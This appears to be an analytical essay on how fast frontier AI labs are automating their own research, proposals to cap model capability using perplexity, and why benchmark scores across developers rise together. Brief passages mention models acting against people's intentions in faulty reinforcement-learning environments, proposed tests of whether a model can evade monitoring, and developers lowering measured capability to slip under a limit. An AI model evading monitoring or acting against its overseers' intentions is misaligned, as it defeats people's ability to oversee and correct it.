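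The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), estimated that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

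Researchers chose to delegate these tasks, and what they delegate changes as agents improve. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, so the overall success rate is 50%. A better agent succeeds at 90% and 30%, so researchers trust it with more hard tasks, which now make up four-fifths of the total. The overall success rate falls to 42%, although the agent is better at both kinds. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes only some of this distortion, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

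A success rate does not measure the speed-up either. If delegated tasks make up a third of all research work and agents finish 46% of them without taking up anyone's time, the remaining work takes 85% of the original time, and research goes about 1.18 times as fast. The speed-up may be smaller if researchers have to wait for computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity.

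Google DeepMind's account was more cautious. In October 2026, the company reported that its internal capability index had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Anthropic's equivalent comes from an outside group, METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main calculation, which uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on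 Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the tuning explanation is right, public scores are a poor guide to which developer is ahead. The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a tentative figure of about 80% and says METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

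| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of delegated tasks that agents finish alone | Growth of an internal index | Growth of a different internal index |
| Result | 46%, up from 23% seven months earlier | Steady | About 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Who made the estimate | The company | The company | METR, with company data |

OpenAI's headline figure describes how well agents do at a given date. The other two describe how fast models are improving, and each compares a company with its own past. If one developer's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, while a rival's have gained 25 a year all along, the first developer has doubled its pace and the second reports no speed-up, yet the second is still improving faster. This example assumes a shared scale, which the real companies do not have. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own version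 of Epoch AI's index, but *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes Anthropic's version as a mixture of external benchmarks and internal ones, which rivals cannot run.

Even one company's figure can look different in public and in private. Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was only just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

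Much of the evidence remains secret because of competition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The information useful to rivals could be a method rather than a score.

The argument that public scores keep rivals' capabilities close is therefore weak for automated AI research. Without comparable published scores, developers cannot try to match a competitor's result, and customers cannot reward the leader. If the leading companies nevertheless stay close, they may be following one another on coding and mathematics tests, which cover skills that a research agent needs. They may also not need a shared target, because each company uses its own research agents and benefits from them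 whether or not anyone else knows how capable they are.

### Dates as targets

Companies might coordinate on goals instead of benchmark scores. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It now says that it has met this goal and is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A rival that believes the date can work out without a benchmark when it would need something similar, and order chips or move staff accordingly.

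Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But the two companies could share that goal without either having taken the idea or the timetable from the other.

An announced date also gives developers little guidance about what to build. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it decided by its own measurements that it had one. By the same measurements, high-level planning accounted for a minimal share of what its agents wrote. A rival could meet the same deadline with a system that planned well and programmed badly. Announced dates might explain why several companies increase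 their spending together, but they would not by themselves give the models similar strengths. Competitors don't publish budgets for automated research, so it is hard to tell whether they changed them after OpenAI's announcement.

### Perplexity as a common limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a number that developers could compare. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues for the measure and publishes OpenAI's own results. He acknowledges that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

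Suppose a model has to predict the sentence "She drank her tea" one word at a time. It gives the correct words probabilities of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.01. Perplexity is the inverse of that product, adjusted for length by taking the nth root for a sentence of n words. Here it is (1/0.01)^(1/4), or 3.16, so the model's average uncertainty was about that of a choice among three equally likely words. A better model might give probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.04 and give a perplexity of 2.24.

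Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is 1.15 for the first model and 0.80 for the second. A lower loss is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These losses mean that the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

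Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and that OpenAI's pause in training that autumn had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

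Unlike ordinary benchmarks, perplexity needs no exam questions or graders, and models are unlikely to reach a ceiling on it soon. It may also work better than a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

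Perplexity is not yet a common scale, because developers split text differently into the pieces, called tokens, that their models read. Suppose two models each give the sentence "She drank her tea" a probability of 0.01. If one reads it as four tokens, its perplexity is (1/0.01)^(1/4), or 3.16. If the other reads it as two, "She drank" and "her tea", its perplexity is (1/0.01)^(1/2), or 10, although it predicted the sentence equally well. Measuring per character instead of per token would solve this problem, but developers also test on different texts. They would need a common text that nobody had trained on, and probably someone independent to keep it.

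### Anthropic's objections

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and the idea of shared measures, but sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

One is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan illustrates this with OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's capability index:

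| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite having almost the same loss.

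The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A yardstick based only on loss would have captured almost none of the rise in AIME scores during that time. Loss has since become more informative because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

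A limit could still slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models that had the same perplexity. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a limit could achieve, because developers under a real limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

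Kaplan next objects that loss is easy to game. A developer competing on a leaderboard tries to make its model look better than it is, but under a limit it would want the model to look worse, which is usually easier. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his point that a change in training can raise the loss without weakening the model, so a developer would lose almost nothing by evading the limit. For instance, a company could train mostly on computer code and accept poor predictions of novels and news.

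Even honestly reported figures can mislead, because a model's perplexity depends on how well calibrated its confidence is as well as on how often it guesses correctly. Suppose two models each have to choose between two words on two occasions. The first gives the right word a probability of 0.4 both times, so it never ranks the right word first, and its perplexity is 2.5. The second gives the right word 0.9 once and 0.1 once, so it is right half the time, but its perplexity is worse, at 3.3.

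The last objection is that capping pretraining would give developers reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and says that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Anthropic's reply that companies could spend the wait developing better training methods, and might then make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

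OpenAI's experience supports the idea that effort would move elsewhere. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most advanced class of models, to more secure environments. The following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed processors. OpenAI concluded that computing power under new controls naturally moves to other uses.

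A limit that developers obeyed could therefore bring them closer together than any leaderboard has. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.70, which one company has reached, while a rival is at 0.76 and lowering its loss by 0.01 a month. If the limit stays in place for six months, the rival catches up in pretraining and both can move on at the same time. Meanwhile, both have the same reason to expand reinforcement learning. Their models could still develop different strengths if one company trained for mathematics and the other for office work.

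Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a capability score taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing independent auditors inside companies to check measurements on models that outsiders cannot use. Before they could track the research speed-up, the companies would have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI now counts finished tasks while Anthropic and Google DeepMind track the growth of separate indices.

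## Why scores on different tests rise together

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which OpenAI and Anthropic have each adapted, can replace dozens of benchmarks with one number only because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. This might be because rival developers are chasing the same scores. The same pattern would appear if all the tests depended on one ability, if customers wanted every skill at once, or if developers shared a training method. The way people build tests can also produce a very similar pattern.

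### Putting many tests on one scale

Most models have taken only a few of the tests in the index, and two models may have none in common. To compare them anyway, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that every score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

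Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.3. Model A scores 50% on the old test and 18% on the new one, so the new test is five points harder. Model B took only the new test and scored 50%, which puts it five points above A. Ho and colleagues linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way with 1,324 scores, which cover fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score among non-reasoning models rose by about six points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while the highest score among all models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

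OpenAI reached 150 in August 2025. Google passed it in November, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days later at 149.97. xAI followed in February 2026, then Z.ai, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba passed 150 between 7 April and 19 May. Each estimate has a margin of error of a few points, so the order of those last four means little. Still, all four reached the same overall level within six weeks, which no single test could have caused.

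### How closely the tests agree

Epoch AI also compared how pairs of tests rank the same models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them C, A, B, D, E, the correlation is 0.7. Tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, agreed only slightly better than tests from different categories, with medians of 0.79 and 0.68. (Epoch AI's notes on its method give these two figures the other way round and mention 15 benchmarks, but the difference is small either way.)

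A correlation of this size can arise almost entirely from comparing older models with newer ones. If five new models all beat five old ones on two tests, the expected rank correlation across all ten is 0.76, even when the two tests' rankings are unrelated within each generation. Epoch AI warns of this effect and notes that METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, which would rank in much the same order on almost any test.

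Time explains only part of the correlation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, took 19 models with scores on the same five tests and subtracted the improvement that their release dates would predict. The average correlation between tests fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. Models of the same age can differ greatly in size and training budget, and a bigger budget tends to raise scores across tests.

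Similar content only partly explains why tests agree. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a 2026 audit of cybersecurity tests, examined whether tasks with similar content ranked models similarly, using 23 tasks and ten models. It found that similarity of content explained about 27% of the variation in how well the rankings agreed. Some tasks with similar content but different grading conventions ranked the models quite differently.

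Principal component analysis is another way to describe this agreement. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive, and the largest are fairly even, so it is much like an average of the test scores. Psychologists call such a component a general factor, an idea that dates to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on human test scores. Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the tests appear to agree more than they do.

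A large general factor reflects how much models differ in overall performance, not how similar their patterns of strengths and weaknesses are, so it is not evidence of a monoculture.

### One ability or many skills

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve every skill.

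Benchmarks could influence developers much more in the contingent world, where each skill has to be paid for separately. Developers then have to choose which skills to pay for, and a popular leaderboard may affect that choice. If there is only one ability to improve, the choice of test hardly matters.

Epoch AI's second component gives some support to the contingent reading. It gives high weights to tests in which agents operate a computer or do office work, and negative weights to tests of video, vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's stated focus on coding agents. If raising one ability improved all the others equally, that focus should not have left a gap in mathematics. But the component is only borderline significant and much smaller than the first.

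Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the cases where their single number predicted scores badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Otherwise the predictions were good. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they explained 81% of the variation on average.

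*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten developers. The correlation was 0.72, so models that were better at repairing software were usually better at science questions too. Anthropic's models averaged 6.9 points below the science score expected from their coding scores, and Google's averaged 5.5 points above it.

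Those averages are less reliable than they look. Giving GPT-5.4 more computing time per question shifted its result on the same measure by 7.8 points, with no new training. Claude Opus 4.6 also came out 12 days before Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic can't have swung towards coding with Sonnet 4.6 and then recovered with Opus 4.6, as Amin describes. The difference between these two models of one generation isn't evidence of a change of direction. The five best coding scores were also within 1.3 points of each other, on a test whose flawed tasks held down the maximum score.

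Reasoning models do not fit neatly with either explanation, that a single ability raises all scores or that developers invest separately in every skill. The training behind o1 raised scores in mathematics, programming and physics together, which suggests a single ability, but it helped much less with biology and some kinds of writing. Part of the general factor may therefore come instead from a training method that rival developers share.

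### A general factor that shrank

Krakauer found that the first component explained less of the variation in scores as models improved, whereas we might expect its share to hold steady if a single ability governed every test. On five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40–60%. A later figure of 64% for AI models is based on only four models and four tests. Krakauer found no statistically reliable second factor in any period.

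Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all scaled up the same kind of model, then began to specialise in code, reasoning or tool use. If that is right, it would count against the idea that common targets make rivals alike, since the public tests were at least as prominent in 2024 as in 2023.

But the general factor would also shrink if developers drew closer in overall level and kept the same strengths and weaknesses. Suppose each model's score on each of five tests is its overall level plus an independent strength or weakness. If the standard deviation of overall levels is three times that of the strengths and weaknesses, the first component explains 92% of the variation in scores. If the spread in levels halves and the strengths and weaknesses stay the same, it explains 75%.

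The models in the later period were probably closer in overall ability. The earlier period includes both Llama 2-70B and GPT-4, which are almost 13 points apart on Epoch AI's index. By the summer of 2024, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were within about a point of one another. The average test score in Krakauer's data also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores near a ceiling leave less room for real differences to show. Seven models in each period are too few to separate specialisation from these other causes.

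### Preparing for the type of question

Developers can raise many scores at once by training a model on the kinds of questions used in tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It differs from contamination because it doesn't require training on the test questions themselves. For instance, a developer might add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data.

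"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 models, split into those trained before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention training practices that may prepare models for the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. For the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored seven points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After every model received the same extra training on questions similar to those in the tests, the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each, too little to distinguish from zero.

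A second experiment pointed to the format of the questions. On two other tests, ARC Challenge (a science exam unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage under the usual method, which checks which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, in the style of MMLU, newer models scored higher than older ones. They had become better at answering that type of question, whatever its subject. If several developers made the same adjustment, their scores would have risen together on every test with that format.

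This finding comes from models from 2024 and earlier, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Today's leading models have all been trained on questions with lettered answers. A follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), gave 61 open models equal training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Chen and colleagues propose the same kind of shared practice for leaderboards.

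| | Tested as released | Tested after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order | about 76% | about 88% |
| Variation explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Alibaba's Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

(The first row converts the average rank agreement of 0.52 and 0.76 into a share of pairs, ignoring ties.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates what models can achieve, and that much of the apparent variety comes from uneven preparation. The first component also rose with the computing used in a model's original training. This favours the view that scores rise together because they reflect a shared underlying capability, at least for these mostly multiple-choice tests and models of up to 14 billion parameters.

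In the experiment, equal preparation for the same 24 tests also moved the models towards a monoculture. Models that rank in the same order on every test differ in overall score but have nearly the same relative strengths and weaknesses. Commercial developers do not prepare equally, and most of the benchmarks in their announcements are different. But the more their preparation overlaps, the more alike we should expect their models to become.

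Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to reasoning models. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further on mathematics, which scored 27 points higher on average in the published results. They then gave every model practice in two stages. Each model first learned the format from one worked problem, then attempted the test questions repeatedly and was rewarded for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. The second stage did not give the models the correct answers.

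Most of the 27-point lead disappeared. The original model could already solve many of the problems and had trailed mainly because it was unfamiliar with the task. However, the models that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its much stronger R1 model kept an advantage. So some joint gains in mathematics were probably easy adjustments that any rival could copy within weeks, while others reflected better reasoning. The experiment covers small open models, and outsiders cannot repeat it on the leading companies' models.

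### A joint jump without a contest

Several developers could appear to improve suddenly on a test at the same time, even if no developer prepared for it or looked at a rival's score. Suppose the leader's ability rises steadily by 14 points a year, as the record score on Epoch AI's index has. A follower improves at the same rate but is three months, or 3.5 points, behind. This delay is realistic, since Google took 103 days to match GPT-5 on the index. The leader and follower both take a test with a slope of 0.3 per point, a figure chosen only for illustration.

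| Months from the date when the leader scores 50% | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 6% | 2% | 4 |
| −4 | 20% | 8% | 12 |
| 0 | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| 4 | 80% | 59% | 22 |
| 8 | 94% | 85% | 9 |
| 12 | 99% | 96% | 3 |

Each developer's score rises from 20% to 80% in about eight months because that part of the curve covers only 9.2 points of ability. Both developers are in this range at the same time for about five of those months. This is a synchronized gain by the definition in the first section, even though neither developer reacted to the other or did anything unusual.

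The gap between the scores is just as misleading. The follower stays 3.5 points of ability behind the leader throughout, but the score gap grows from four points to 24 and then shrinks to three, as if the leader had pulled ahead and the follower had then nearly caught up. A steeper test exaggerates this effect. With a slope of 0.6, each developer's score would rise from 20% to 80% in four months.

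Test makers also choose where on the curve a benchmark starts. They want to tell the best models apart, so they look for tasks that current models fail, and Epoch AI suspects that tests with embarrassingly low scores get the most attention. Scores began below 2% on FrontierMath and below 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls every benchmark the product of an era. If all the leading models start near zero and keep improving, they will climb the steep part of the curve in the following year or two.

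Selecting tasks by failure adds a smaller distortion. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate tasks, and the test maker keeps the roughly 700 that it failed on one run. The model's score at launch is zero, but on a second run the same model would score about 30% without having improved. Careful test makers avoid this by having models attempt each task several times. When Artificial Analysis shortened a test of research-level physics, it dropped only the 30 questions that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts.

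For these reasons, a rise that begins soon after a benchmark appears is poor evidence that the benchmark caused the rise. But the curve does not show why ability rises by 14 points a year. Epoch AI calculates that rate from public benchmarks, so if developers train for those tests, the rate already includes the effect.

### What an equal total leaves out

Two models with the same score need not have solved the same tasks. On the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 42%, or about 55 of the 132 tasks, but the published scores don't show how many tasks both models solved. They might have solved the same 55. If they had no solved tasks in common, their results would differ on 84% of the test. If their successes were unrelated, their results would differ on about 49%.

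Results by type of question narrow the possible explanations. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. On the knowledge half, Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%, so only one of them was right on at least 8% of those questions. Their totals on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were 58 and 57, but Astra led by 11 points on the hard physics questions and Opus led by four on FrontierCode. Six different models took first place on at least one of the index's nine tests.

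Questions that are easy for one company's model also tend to be easy for the others. If each of seven models had an independent 95% chance of solving any physics question on any attempt, all seven would solve a given question on all five attempts only 17% of the time. They did so on 30 of the 70 questions, or 43%. Any of the explanations so far would predict this pattern.

### Gaps that open

Scores do not always rise together. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The highest score was 2.5% at first. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

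Fable's 20-point lead over Astra is weaker evidence against developers moving in step than it looks. The scores are in the range where a small improvement in ability raises the score a lot, so it helps to compare odds (successes per failure) instead. The record odds rose 27-fold in little more than a year. At that pace, Fable's odds, which are 2.6 times Astra's, amount to a lead of less than four months, and Astra came out about two months before Fable.

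Anthropic's models also probably don't have a particular strength in freelance work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21%, the same as Astra, and the two were nearly tied on the Artificial Analysis index. Fable 5.2 was far ahead of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 too, with the standard scaffold. Fable 5.2's lead is an exception to the claim that the leading companies are always level, but it looks more like a difference in overall ability than in particular strengths.

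Another gap widened without any model changing. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader in version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index, and 12 points behind in version 5, published on 27 October 2026. The best of the open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released for download, and the best of those that had been released were 26 points behind.

Changing the weights in an index can change the gap between two models even if their test scores stay the same. Suppose a closed model and an open model both score 60 on one test, but on a second test the closed model scores 60 and the open model scores 30. The gap between their index scores is 3 points if the second test counts for 10% of the index, and 12 points if it counts for 40%.

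Version 5 removed three tests, added two and replaced or revised three others. One of the new tests, Terminal-Bench-Science, has a weight of 15%. Opus 5.5 scored 59% on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34%, which accounts for almost four points of the 12-point gap between their overall scores. HLE-Diamond accounts for another three. Kimi scored higher than every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so giving that test more weight would have narrowed the gap.

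The wider gap may still be real. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, and Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively. The old three-point gap may have been too small because the earlier index rewarded this tuning. The new tests are also harder, which moves scores from the top of the curve to the middle, where they rise faster. A developer that trails by a constant amount of time therefore falls further behind in percentage points.

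Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each era, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes. In each era, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model. Faster imitation could explain this, and so could faster progress by everyone. When the frontier moved at six points a year on Epoch AI's index, a six-point gap took a year to cross, but at 14 points a year it takes about five months.

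### How to isolate the effect of a benchmark

Most of the evidence so far, including Arena's catch-up results, consists of scores on tests that everyone already knew about. Researchers could set up the missing comparison with similar skills that have no public benchmark.

Researchers could write secret tests for pairs of skills, such as reading engineering drawings and checking insurance claims. The two tests in a pair would need the same difficulty and slope, which the researchers could check on older models. Customers should also want both skills about equally. For a year, the researchers would run both tests on every new model and tell nobody. Then they would toss a coin for each pair, publish one test with a leaderboard, and keep the other secret for a second year. They would choose by coin toss because test makers otherwise tend to publicise skills that are about to improve anyway.

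Suppose that in the first year developers gain 12 points of ability on both skills. In the second year they gain 20 points on the publicised skill and 14 on the other, which is measured by the secret test. General progress accounts for two of the extra eight points on the publicised skill, since the other skill also gained two more than in the first year, and publicity accounts for the remaining six. If one underlying ability explained everything, the two skills would keep rising at the same rate. The researchers would have to measure gains in points of ability rather than percentage points, because the same gain in ability raises a percentage score more in the middle of the curve than near the top.

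As with the proposed French medical test, a second secret test in a different format would show how much of the six points came from practising for the test. The researchers would also compare the developers with one another to find out whether publicity makes rivals alike. If the leaderboard has this effect, their profiles should become more similar on the publicised skills than on the secret ones.

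One pair of tests would not be enough, because with 200 tasks in each test and scores near 50%, chance alone could produce an apparent effect of up to 14 percentage points for a single model. A dozen pairs would reduce that to about four points. Spillover is a harder problem. If training on engineering drawings also helps with insurance claims, scores on the secret test rise too, and the comparison understates the effect of publicity.

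Epoch AI proposes a simpler way to test its two interpretations: finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and seeing whether scores on it track the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what a model saw in training, and so can't tell what is unusual for it.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain with closed models, since the company that runs the model receives every question. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can run them on their own computers. Their old versions also remain available, so researchers can take the "before" measurements now. They could write new tests for software repair, which SWE-bench Verified made prominent in August 2024, and for a comparable skill that never had a well-known benchmark. They could then run both sets of tests on open models released before and after that date. Without the coin toss, people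 could dispute the choice of the second skill, but the comparison would take weeks instead of years.
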